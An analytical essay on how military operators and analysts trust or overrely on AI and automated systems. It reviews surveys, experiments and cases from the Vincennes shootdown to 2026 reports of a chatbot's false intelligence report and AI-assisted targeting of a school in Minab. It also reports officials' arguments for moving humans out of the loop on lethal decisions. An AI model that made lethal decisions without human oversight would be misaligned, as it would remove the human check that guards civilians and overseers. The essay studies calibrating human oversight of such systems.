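Analysts said that a record of past uses and the chance to experiment with a model would help them judge its accuracy. They also wanted language models to cite sources accurately so that they could check them. The institute's earlier study of analysts found that technical explanations of machine learning tended to focus on mathematics, according to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*. An analyst who has to defend a judgement to a minister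 would probably find the intercepted message behind a classification more useful than the weight the model gave each variable.

In *Human-Machine Collaboration in Intelligence Analysis*, Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues (2023) worked with professional analysts from British, American and international agencies on how intelligent tools can support analysts without becoming opaque or encouraging inappropriate trust. Accurate citations help with both problems, but only if the analyst has time to open them.

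According to Hughes and colleagues, the senior officials in the exercise examined the AI's output much more closely than officials usually examine other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with models they could not interpret, and they asked for corroboration from open or secret sources. Only a minority asked about the system's past performance, testing or training, which would have helped them judge how far to trust it.

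Asking for a second source is often sound. In the dangerous sector of the earlier detector example, a contact flagged once had a 79 percent chance of being hostile, below the 91 percent needed to fire. If a second, independent source with the same accuracy also flags the contact, the chance rises to 97 percent. In the quiet sector, two flags raise it only to 62 percent. The second source adds much less if it isn't independent, for instance if the same decoy can fool both sensors.

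The officials were also more confident that AI could identify events than that it could work out their causes. They would let its output trigger an investigation or direct the search for more information, but not justify a high-stakes action by itself. Hughes and colleagues link this partly to the lack of a robust process for assuring AI systems. Another likely reason is that people can check whether an event happened. A photograph can confirm that vehicles have left a base, but it can't show whether they left to attack or to train. The German soldiers' AI tool gives this caution some support, since it helped most clearly with short factual questions. In threat assessment, such caution would make people more willing to accept a machine's identification of an object than its assessment of what the enemy intends.

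These were the views of senior officials, though, and analysts may not share them. The exercise also had no comparison group that saw the same intelligence without a mention of AI, so it can't show how much of the scrutiny was due to the AI label. Hughes and colleagues add that participants may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. Being observed gives officials a good reason to question reports they would normally accept.

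In normal work, officials may never get the chance to be careful about AI, because they usually take an analyst's confidence rating at face value. Interviewees generally thought a finished report needed only a note that AI had been used. The analyst is responsible for factoring the model's error rates into her rating. If she overestimates the model's reliability, an official who distrusts AI may still rely on its output because he trusts her.

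### The Air Force debates its agents

The US Air Force discussed trust publicly in September 2026, as it prepared to use more AI agents. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reported that making leaders and operators comfortable with agents would require new doctrine, training and permissions. Permissions can increase reliance on agents without making anyone more comfortable, because an agent with permission to act can do so whether or not an operator believes it.

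At a conference that month, Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the weapons company Epirus, said that trust is crucial when operators have only seconds to respond to a mass of drones. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports his view that people should begin in the loop and eventually move outside it. Hiatt argued that officers will be willing to fire a directed-energy weapon, and so save scarce interceptors, if they trust it to destroy drones cheaply and with little damage to anything else.

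He is partly describing a change in how much harm a wasted shot does. Suppose an interceptor wasted on a harmless object does a tenth as much harm as a missed drone. By the earlier formula, the officer should fire if the chance of a threat is above about 9 percent. If a wasted burst of energy does only a hundredth as much harm as a missed drone, he should fire above about 1 percent. He would then use the new weapon more readily even if he trusted the software that identifies drones no more than before. The calculation would change if friendly aircraft were nearby.

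Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, had set a different condition in July. He said the service should let AI decide whom to kill once it is confident that AI does this better than people, according to Military Times' *‘Let the AI do it’* (2026). He pointed out that AI is never afraid or tired, and recalled flying in an F-16 whose AI matched an experienced pilot in another aircraft. But that flight tested how well the AI could manoeuvre, not whether it could tell an enemy from a civilian. He also proposed using simulations to find out whether operators' interventions are necessary. This would be a better test because it would record when people override a machine that is right.

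Major General Luke Cropsey, who was responsible for the Air Force's battle-management programmes, preferred to keep uses of AI narrow at first. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he explained that operators would then have a good sense of what the results should look like and could check them. Hiatt, however, expects operators to lack the time for such checks.

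Air Force leaders also plan to give everyone basic AI literacy, according to Military Times' *Air Force experimenting with using AI for promotion boards* (2026). If airmen resemble the civilians in Horowitz and Kahn's survey, this could increase overreliance at first.

The speakers were company executives, generals and a former secretary, and none presented data on what airmen think. Their statements are evidence of what leaders and suppliers want airmen to trust.

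### Why combat may change the answer

One officer in Lushenko's survey wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." His answer may not predict what he would do during a missile raid. He could give every system a low rating in the survey without risk to himself, but ignoring a warning in a raid might kill him. He might therefore act on the warning without trusting the system any more than before.

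An operator in combat would also have different information from the officers surveyed, who were told how precise each system was and how many people it had harmed. The operator sees a flag and doesn't know whether jamming or a new kind of decoy has made the system less accurate since its last test. Someone who sincerely says he would trust only a very precise system can't apply that standard without a current figure for its precision.

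Officials in a meeting can ask for a second source, but an air-defence crew may not have one. Hughes and colleagues note that checking AI output by hand could use up the time the AI saved. Under a deadline, people who want corroboration have to act without it or fail to act, and we can't infer which they would choose from their stated preference.

Lushenko acknowledges that his survey could not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis. Stress and a night without sleep had no clear overall effect on reliance in the laboratory, so those conditions would not necessarily increase it. Danger might instead change officers' priorities. They gave most weight to civilian casualties in the survey, but they might give more weight to saving their own soldiers if those soldiers were under attack.

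Need can also make people use a system before they have decided whether to trust it. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said that necessity had spurred his service to apply machine-learning tools in combat (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). People surveyed before the campaign might have expressed doubts about the same tools, and those surveyed afterwards might express more trust because they had already depended on them.

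Although a mock battle cannot reproduce the fear of being killed, researchers could use one to test how well peacetime answers predict behaviour. They would ask soldiers to rate a system beforehand, then record whether the soldiers follow its correct and incorrect warnings. If the ratings predict behaviour during quiet periods but not during an attack, a commander should not use them to judge how a crew will behave in combat.

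## The record from real operations

Participants in mock battles do not face the threat of death. In a few real operations, crews and analysts have had to decide whether to trust a machine's output. Official inquiries documented some of these cases closely, while accounts of others rely on anonymous sources. What the machine displayed matters in each case, and popular accounts often get it wrong.

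### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed about 290 people. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar and displayed them to the crew. The official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), supports only part of the common claim that Aegis had correctly identified the airliner and that the crew overruled it.

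Aegis measured the flight correctly. Its recordings show the aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air route and sending a code that civilian aircraft use, though military aircraft can send it too. But Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, because it was not designed to distinguish types of aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that making this distinction was "still a matter for human judgment".

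The crew made that judgement and got it wrong. One operator was using a separate device that prompts aircraft to transmit their codes. He had to set its range by hand, and he left it set near Bandar Abbas airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. The device picked up a military code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and the investigators thought an aircraft on the ground could have sent it. He reported a possible F-14, and a colleague added that label to the airliner's symbol on the large screen, which then showed the crew's guess alongside the radar data.

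The large screen could not show altitude in real time. An officer who wanted to know whether the aircraft was climbing had to read a smaller display at his own console. Shortly before the captain fired, a crew member began announcing that it was descending, and several others later remembered it flying much lower than it was:

| Distance from the ship | Altitude in the Aegis recordings | Altitude a crew member remembered |
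| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles, at launch | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |
| 8 nautical miles, on impact | 13,500 feet | 7,000 feet |

The captain's main adviser on air threats did not check the Aegis console in front of him before passing on reports that the aircraft was descending. He testified that he had worked with the men who made the reports and had no reason to doubt them. He trusted them enough not to look at the console, so he never weighed Aegis against their reports.

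The ship faced nearly every part of operational threat at once. It was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots added to the tension in the control room. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft. Most aircraft over the Gulf were harmless, and at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control centre in one week that month. But the crew had good reason to assume a much higher base rate of hostile aircraft than for the Gulf as a whole, because this one had left an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, 27 minutes away from any scheduled departure, and was heading for a ship in combat.

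The recordings leave no serious doubt about how the aircraft flew, but it is less certain why the crew reported a descent. After consulting two navy medical specialists, the investigators suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that a crew member under stress unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. They also thought he might have confused range with altitude. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* offers a different explanation. It says the airliner briefly had two track numbers, and Aegis kept one and gave the other to a US Navy jet far away. When Rogers asked about the reassigned number, he heard that the aircraft was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The inquiry's timeline gives this some support, because it records an operator calling up that number for an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. If this explanation is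 right, the software's design helped to mislead the crew.

The reviewing officers also disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted that it would have settled the decision. The investigators believed that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

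Officers elsewhere relied too much on Aegis. The frigate USS *Sides* was about 18 miles away and was not fighting the gunboats. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, her captain saw the aircraft climbing and judged it to be an airliner, but he assumed that Aegis gave *Vincennes* a better picture and kept this judgment to himself. The admiral who agreed to the engagement had no live data of his own, and the investigators listed his confidence in Aegis among his reasons.

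*Sides* was not under fire, so its crew offers the closest comparison in this case with the crew of *Vincennes*. The comparison suggests that the gunfight contributed to the mistake. But the aircraft was flying straight at *Vincennes* and would have passed *Sides* at a distance, so the two crews were judging different dangers.

### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Five years earlier, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty when a computerised early-warning system reported an American missile launch. He correctly judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack to his superiors. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, notes that people sometimes credit Petrov with saving the world.

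Petrov later said he had doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only a handful of missiles. His reasoning about the base rate was sound. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, and that the system raised a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Even if it never missed a real attack, only about 1 percent of its warnings would be genuine. If a real attack would probably involve hundreds of missiles, a warning of very few would be even less credible.

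Petrov was under extreme threat in one sense, since a real attack would have killed him and much of his country, and he had minutes to decide. Fear did not make him follow the machine. But we know his reasons mostly from interviews he gave years later, when he knew he had been right. If the missiles had been real, the same decision on the same evidence would be the most disastrous known example of underreliance.

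### Patriot batteries, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot tracks and classifies objects and can engage them in automatic or semi-automatic mode, according to an Army psychologist's history of the system published by CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank.

The Tornado case is easier to reconstruct because of the British inquiry. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, a symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming directly towards them. The crew queried it electronically for a friendly code and got no reply. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the Tornado's transmitter had probably lost power, although it seemed to the aircraft's crew to be working. The Patriot crew fired, in line with their rules of engagement.

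The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they had good reason to feel threatened, because the battery had engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. The crew made the decision to launch. Some reports say that the battery was in "autonomous mode", which here means that it was working alone. FlightGlobal links the mode to communications equipment that was still on its way to the Gulf.

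The crew acted on a wrong classification, in line with their Army training. According to a copy of the inquiry's summary on a pilots' forum, *Gulf Tornado BOI Published*, crews were taught to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The inquiry listed the training, the firing doctrine and the transmitter failure as contributory factors. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

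The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view of the Patriot force as a whole. Its operating protocol was largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq they faced nine ballistic missiles among 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The Army already knew from exercises that the system positively identified too few aircraft, according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The overreliance therefore began in the doctrine, and a questionnaire given to the crew might have found only that they trusted the system as instructed.

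Patriot's friendly-fire record looks worse as a share of engagements than as a share of the opportunities for error. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that 18 percent of Patriot's engagements hit friendly aircraft, which matches two aircraft out of 11 engagements. The Defense Science Board instead considered how often Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft. With about 60 batteries and 41,000 flights, that could have happened millions of times, so even a very rare fault would eventually kill someone.

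The total of 11 engagements also combines labels with different records. All nine genuine targets were ballistic missiles. If there were no other engagements, the "anti-radiation missile" label led to only one launch, at a friendly aircraft. A crew could have had good reason to trust the system's ballistic-missile warnings but no record of success to justify trusting its anti-radiation-missile warnings. Lee and See would describe trusting both equally as a lack of functional specificity.

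The Board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. In the F/A-18 case, it is much less clear what the crew believed.

### Gaza, from 2023

In the Gaza war, the reported problem was the number of targets rather than an incoming missile. Keating cites the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine*, whose sources said military personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected members of Hamas and other groups. They did so despite evidence that up to 10 percent of its identifications were wrong. Some sources said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

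At that speed, one officer could approve 180 targets an hour. If a tenth were wrong and the check caught none of them, 18 of those people would be misidentified. By the earlier calculation, an officer who considers a wrong strike ten times as bad as letting a hostile person go should require a probability of about 91 percent that the target is hostile. A system that is right 90 percent of the time falls just short of that, even without counting harm to bystanders.

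The Israeli military denied the account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants, that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The 20-second figure comes from a few anonymous sources, and nobody outside the military has been able to check it against records. It may apply to only some officers in the first weeks.

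Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that the officers trusted Lavender. In December 2024, the New York Times put more of the responsibility on commanders, reporting that an order issued on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike, far more than before. An officer whose superiors have approved the system, loosened the limits and demanded more targets may spend 20 seconds on each because they expect him to work that fast. If so, he would probably approve targets just as quickly if human analysts had drawn up the list, and telling him about automation bias would change very little.

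People who approve targets from a headquarters are usually in little personal danger. The aspects of operational threat most relevant here were workload, the fear of another attack like that of 7 October, and the harm a mistake would do to other people.

### The school in Minab, 2026

American planners worked even faster at the start of the war with Iran. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Maven ranked targets using a language model and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Many people shared the work and some of it must have preceded the war, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a particular target. But a person who receives a ranked target with a written justification has less to do than one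 who must assemble the case, much like the participants who only had to confirm a drone's classification.

One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Counts of the dead range from more than 150 to at least 168, most of them children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but a wall had separated the two for about a decade.

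The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most of what is known comes from officials who described it to Bloomberg. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) summarises their account that the main targeting database still listed the site as a military facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to that database.

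Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that these officials blamed the data but also thought some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that identifying such deficiencies is not its responsibility and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both could be right, since staff may have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the data was sound when the software had no function for giving such warnings. This would be an error of omission, and a clearer one than missing a soldier the software failed to flag, because a detector is at least designed to find soldiers.

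The officials also mentioned the order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets, and cuts in the staff responsible for protecting civilians. Any of these might have been enough to let the error through. Nobody has established that an AI system decided to attack the school. Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, but a recommendation based on a wrong database entry isn't evidence that the software malfunctioned, since an analyst working from the same entry without the software could have made the same mistake.

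Former military officials told Semafor in March that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had maintained the outdated data. That identifies who made the original error, but doesn't explain why nobody caught it. To find out whether Maven made people less likely to catch it, investigators would need to know who reviewed the target, what imagery they opened and how they had reviewed similar targets before they began using Maven.

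### The Chinese ship, 2026

During the same war, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. CNN revealed the incident in September, and Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises it in detail. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined it with open sources and classified intercepts. The chatbot wrongly identified parts for a nuclear weapons programme among the cargo. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the report more closely and found the mistake.

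Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, although nobody has said publicly what checks the analyst made. It is less true of the officials who received the report. They seem to have learned that AI had helped to produce it only when they examined it shortly before the operation, so until then they were trusting a colleague and a familiar format. The scepticism that senior British officials showed towards AI-derived intelligence in their exercise would not have helped, because officials who did not know AI was involved would have had no reason to apply it.

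Officials apparently examined the report most closely when they were about to act on it, as one would expect if higher stakes make people more careful. It is just as possible that this late check was routine, or that someone had a separate reason for doubt.

CNN relied on people familiar with the incident. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. The threat to the analyst is even less clear. The United States was at war, but there is no public evidence that the analyst was in danger or short of time.

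### What the cases leave out

These cases show that people under threat can rely on a system too much or too little. The Patriot crew acted on a wrong label, while the officers on *Vincennes* didn't consult correct data on the console in front of them. Laboratory studies could not have shown that trained crews make such errors when lives are at stake.

But these cases can't show how often crews misjudge a system's warnings, because investigators study a decision when it ends in disaster or comes close. If a crew accepts a correct warning and shoots down a missile, few people ask whether the crew checked the warning first. If a crew rejects a false alarm, there is usually no event to investigate. Petrov's case is famous partly because such cases are rarely reported.

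Suppose two air-defence forces each shoot down ten friendly aircraft after a false "hostile" label. Operators in the first force saw 1,000 false labels and rejected 990, while those in the second saw 12 and rejected two. The first force followed 1 percent of its false labels and the second 83 percent, yet their accident files would look the same. The "millions" of observations in the Patriot report do not solve this problem, because they show how many chances the system had to misclassify a friendly aircraft but not how often it did so and a crew held fire.

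Rejecting a correct warning probably leaves even less trace. If the enemy then kills someone, people naturally blame the enemy, but they look for another explanation when a force hits a friendly aircraft or a school full of children. The public record may therefore contain more cases of overreliance than underreliance even if the two are equally common.

The presence of danger in these cases also does not show that danger caused the errors. If a crew makes 90 percent of its important decisions under threat, it will make about 90 percent of its mistakes under threat too, even if threat has no effect. We would need to compare these decisions with the same crew's decisions in quieter conditions. Armed forces could do this if their systems logged every recommendation, what the operator did, and what the contact was, as far as anyone could later establish.

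A crew's apparent response to immediate danger may also partly reflect its institution's response to an earlier mistake. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS *Stark*. The Navy then gave its captains revised rules stressing that they need not wait for an attacker to shoot first, and the investigators listed the *Stark* incident among the reasons for Rogers's decision.

### Why the Israeli experiments point the other way

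Reports from Gaza describe officers approving a machine's targets almost automatically, while the Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* approved strikes less readily when the information came from a system than when it came from analysts. These findings may not conflict, because officers who prefer analysts may still approve nearly every target a machine produces. Nobody has compared how officers in Gaza treated targets from the two sources.

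The participants were also free to refuse. No commander had set them a quota or told them that the system was good enough, and turning down an imaginary strike had no consequences for them. In a headquarters, approval is expected, and refusing takes time and may require an explanation. This seems to me the most likely reason for the difference, because it would affect behaviour even if attitudes were the same. It would also explain why the later reporting focuses on orders rather than on what individual officers believed.

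A long shift of approvals may also make people pay less attention to the source, an effect that a short questionnaire cannot reproduce. In real operations, people do not always know the source. The officials who nearly sent troops onto the Chinese ship could not discount the AI-generated intelligence because they thought it was an analyst's work, whereas the experiment depended on telling participants whether a person or an AI was the source.

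The samples also differ: the experiments were large, while the account of Lavender depends on a few people who chose to speak to journalists, perhaps because what they had seen disturbed them. Survey participants may have read about Lavender beforehand and answered in ways that made them appear more careful. An experiment could separate some of these explanations by giving serving officers a long series of targets, telling half of the officers that their commander expects quick approvals, and showing the source for only some of the targets. If the officers told to expect this pressure showed no preference for human analysts, but the others kept that preference throughout the series, command pressure would be a better explanation than fatigue.

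## What brings trust into line with reliability

A better display will probably change little if orders or quotas make officers approve targets quickly. When officers are free to judge, designers and commanders can try to help them accept a system's good advice and reject its bad advice. They can tell users how often the system errs, show its reasons, explain its output in more detail, train people differently, adapt the display to the user's trust, or change the procedure for approving recommendations. Most experiments on these remedies used students, and none of those described here varied the level of danger.

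### Telling users the error rates

A user who knows how often a system errs can work out what a warning is worth, instead of guessing from a few memorable mistakes. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested this with 70 students in Canada. The students searched sonar images for mines, helped by software that drew a box round anything it took for one. Half of the images contained a mine. The software was right on 83 percent of images throughout, but the researchers changed its balance of errors between two blocks of 100 images:

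| Setting | Mines boxed | Mine-free images boxed | Share of boxes that were right | Share of unboxed images with a mine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few false alarms | 39 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 87% | 20% |
| Many false alarms | 45 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 79% | 12% |

Before each block, the researchers told one group whether the false-alarm rate was high or low and gave a percentage. The other group knew only that the setting could change. The uninformed students became more willing to report a mine when the software raised more alarms, although the number of mines stayed the same. The informed students barely changed, and they rated the software as more trustworthy.

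But knowing the rate made no significant difference to how well students told mines from other objects. After some practice, the students as a whole were right 84 percent of the time without the software and 81 or 82 percent with it, so they had little to gain by relying on it. The higher trust ratings don't show better calibration either, because the experiment didn't establish how much trust in the software was warranted.

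The informed students may also have received a misleading false-alarm rate. According to the script, the software would raise a false alarm on 24 or 12 percent of trials, but these were percentages of the mine-free images only. Across all images, the rates were 12 and 6 percent.

Even an operator who knows the correct false-alarm rate can't judge from it alone how likely a box is to be right, because that also depends on how common mines are. Where one image in 100 contains a mine, only about 6 percent of the same software's boxes would be right at the first setting and 4 percent at the second. Knocton and colleagues suggest that researchers test whether users do better when they know this share. A navy that gave its operators the figure would have to revise it for each area, and it would be wrong as soon as an enemy laid decoys.

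The students played a naval commander in uncharted waters, but the only stake was a bonus of ten Canadian dollars promised to the top quarter. The experiment did not vary time pressure, so it can't show whether people use an error rate when they have only seconds to decide.

### Showing the reasons

An operator can check a recommendation more easily if she knows what it is based on. The US Army Research Laboratory tested this in two experiments that Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) report in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*. In the first, 60 people with an average age of 21 each guided a simulated convoy through a town. A software agent suggested 18 route changes, six of them wrong. Participants also watched camera feeds for hostile people and read messages from headquarters, some of which gave them reason to overrule the agent.

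A third of the participants saw only the agent's suggestion. Another third also saw the agent's reason for it, and the rest saw the suggestion, the reason and how many hours earlier the agent had received the information.

| | Suggestion only | With reason | With reason and age of information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 54% | 19% | 44% |
| Right suggestions accepted | 93% | 91% | 94% |
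| Trust score (12–84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

Showing participants the agent's reason for a suggestion cut their acceptance of wrong suggestions by almost two-thirds and hardly affected their acceptance of right ones, as a remedy for overreliance should. This probably helped because participants could compare the reason with what headquarters had told them. If the reason was to avoid fog and headquarters had just reported that the fog had cleared, participants could easily see the mistake.

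Adding the age of the information undid most of this gain. Wright and colleagues think the age made the picture ambiguous, since a four-hour-old report may no longer be true. But hiding the age would be a poor solution. Old information seems to have led to the Minab strike, and a reviewer who knew the date of the entry would have had a reason to look again. It might work better to state what the age implies, for example that nobody has photographed the site since an analyst last noted changes there.

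The trust scores would have been a bad guide to which display to buy. Participants who saw only the reason made the best decisions and gave the lowest scores, although their scores were significantly lower only than those of the group that also saw the information's age. Participants who used the display with the highest score accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as those who saw only the reason.

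In another experiment from the same laboratory, *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students monitored a display about a robot travelling with an infantry squad. Trust rose during the session among students who saw the robot's status and reasoning, but not among those who saw only its status or those who also saw predictions and their uncertainty. The students answered questions about the robot but did not have to decide whether to follow it, and the three groups understood the situation equally well. The rise could therefore have brought trust closer to the robot's reliability or further from it.

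An agent's reasons may also matter less to people who already have a lot of information. In the second convoy experiment, participants received information about the proposed route as well as the current one. Access to the agent's reasons then had little effect on how many wrong suggestions they accepted, and differences between individuals mattered more. A duty officer with live video might likewise gain less from a stated reason than a radar operator who sees only a symbol.

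The convoy always met the same number of threats. Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion. The simulation then paused until they accepted or rejected it, so they had unlimited time to compare the reason given with their messages.

### Explaining in more detail

A longer explanation can help people judge a system's output, but it can also simply persuade them to accept it. It seems to have had both effects in the audit of drone alerts. The Israeli experiments with fuller information can't show which effect the added information had.

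Participants in the drone audit rated the chatbot's explanations as slightly more useful than the dashboard's (4.10 versus 3.90), but their ratings of how well they understood the classifier were closer. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that fluent text makes uncertainty less noticeable. They propose making users do some work before they can agree. For example, when the classifier's confidence was low, users would have to match its claim to a specific pattern in the data before confirming a countermeasure.

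They did not test this idea, and a rule triggered by low confidence would miss errors that the classifier makes with high confidence. Some of the 20 alerts in their experiment were errors of this kind.

Another possibility is to let users choose how much detail they see. Hood (2023) tested this in *The Devil You Don't Know*, a monograph from the US National Intelligence University. In the first test, 47 imagery analysts counted four-door cars in blurred satellite pictures with advice from software. Some saw a single recommended number, while others saw the output of six statistical models and had to pick the one that fitted best. Those who picked a model were off by 3.9 cars on average, compared with 6.1 for those who saw the single number.

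In the second experiment, Hood recruited 124 current and former business analysts and editors from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to count mistakes in a text. Half of them could choose between the simple and the detailed format. About two-thirds of these preferred the simple one, but people with a choice, whichever format they picked, were as accurate as people who had to use the detailed one.

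This result is open to doubt. Of the people who had a choice, 89 percent finished the task, compared with 45 percent of those who had none, so the people who remained in the two groups may also have differed in patience. Hood also reports the same pair of averages for mistakes and for self-rated reliance, so at least one pair is probably an error and the size of the benefit is uncertain.

We can also learn little about calibration from these experiments. The software's numbers were random, although they averaged out at the right answer, and the detailed statistics were artificial. An analyst could not have learned from the statistics when to follow the advice, and people who saw them did not follow it more closely. The detailed format may have made people look harder at the pictures, which would be useful but is different from knowing when the software is right. Neither experiment varied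 danger or time pressure.

### Training and exercises

The West Point comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of skill, and the other evidence on training is mostly indirect. Participants in the convoy experiments trained for about an hour and a half and had to score 90 percent on a test before they could start. Those who weren't shown the agent's reasons still accepted more than half of its wrong suggestions, so learning to operate a system evidently does not teach people when to doubt it.

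Practice at the underlying task may help more. The students in the sonar experiment were right 70 percent of the time in their first block without software and 84 percent in their second, a much larger change than any the software produced. Some of this improvement may have come from seeing the software's boxes between the two blocks. But in the aircraft experiments, the people who did best during practice took less advice, and someone who can recognise a mine unaided has better grounds for rejecting a wrong box.

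Training people on the display they will use may also matter. In two other experiments by Hood, 260 people recruited online played film executives and chose which films to make, using recommendations from software. Participants he had led to feel inexpert accepted more recommendations if the advice switched between words and percentages after the practice rounds. Choosing films is very different from assessing threats, and these choices had no right answer. Still, a newly posted analyst could have the same problem if a software update changes the display between training and deployment.

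Exercises could also include the system's failures. A crew that has seen jamming, decoys and false labels in training should recognise them sooner in combat. The Patriot crews' lack of practice at spotting false alarms supports holding such exercises, but does not show that they work. An army could test them by randomly assigning crews to exercises with and without planted failures, then comparing how many right and wrong labels each group accepts in a later mock raid.

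One training course at the start of a posting is unlikely to be enough for software that keeps changing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that operators of adaptive systems need to keep updating their understanding of how the system behaves. An agent that carries information from one mission to the next may act differently a month later without anyone announcing a change.

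### Displays that respond to trust

An adaptive interface is designed to correct users' trust while they work. The system estimates the user's trust from ratings, behaviour or bodily signals, and compares it with an estimate of its own reliability in the present conditions. If trust seems too high, the display might show a warning or the raw image. If trust seems too low, it might show the system's recent successes. The system then measures trust again to see whether it needs further correction.

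Comparing a person's trust with the system's reliability is the hardest step for an adaptive interface. A system that could detect all its own errors could correct them, so the interface can help only where the system can detect bad conditions but not which of its answers are wrong. Okamura and Yamada tested such a case in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020). People used a simulated drone to inspect a road for potholes, and its automatic detection became less reliable in bad weather. When their behaviour suggested that they were relying on it too much, a simple cue prompted them to reconsider, and this improved their choices between automatic and manual inspection. Everyone can see bad weather, but successful deception by an enemy leaves the system's confidence unchanged, so nothing would trigger a cue.

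A simpler adaptive display used prompts to encourage busy Army aviators to hand over a task. The prompts appeared only when an aviator's performance dropped, regardless of how reliable the automation was. To match trust to reliability more closely, they would have to appear only when the automation was likely to do better than the aviator.

Threat would make every step of the loop harder, because the system could register fear or a heavy workload as a change in trust. A display that changes during a raid also gives the operator one more thing to interpret. Richard and colleagues conclude from earlier research that adaptive cues improve reliance in some tasks, but the evidence doesn't support a broader claim.

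### Procedures for accepting advice

Commanders can change the steps people must take before acting on the software's advice, without changing the software. For example, they can require officers to record their own judgement before seeing the system's, which is meant to stop the advice from shaping what they notice. But recording a judgement first does not reliably make people stand by it, as the drone task with the robot showed.

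Having officers judge a contact before they see the system's label also shows how often they disagree with the system and what they do next. Once a headquarters learned what the contacts really were, it could calculate RAIR and RSR for its own staff. Hiding the label on one contact in 20 until the officer had judged it would be enough to build up a record without slowing down every decision.

A rule that requires a second source helps only if the two sources are independent. Another program that read the same outdated database would have confirmed the school in Minab as a military site. In the case of the Chinese ship, an officer who separately found an intercept the chatbot had used might have counted it twice. The rule therefore has to specify what counts as independent, for example an image taken by another sensor within the past week.

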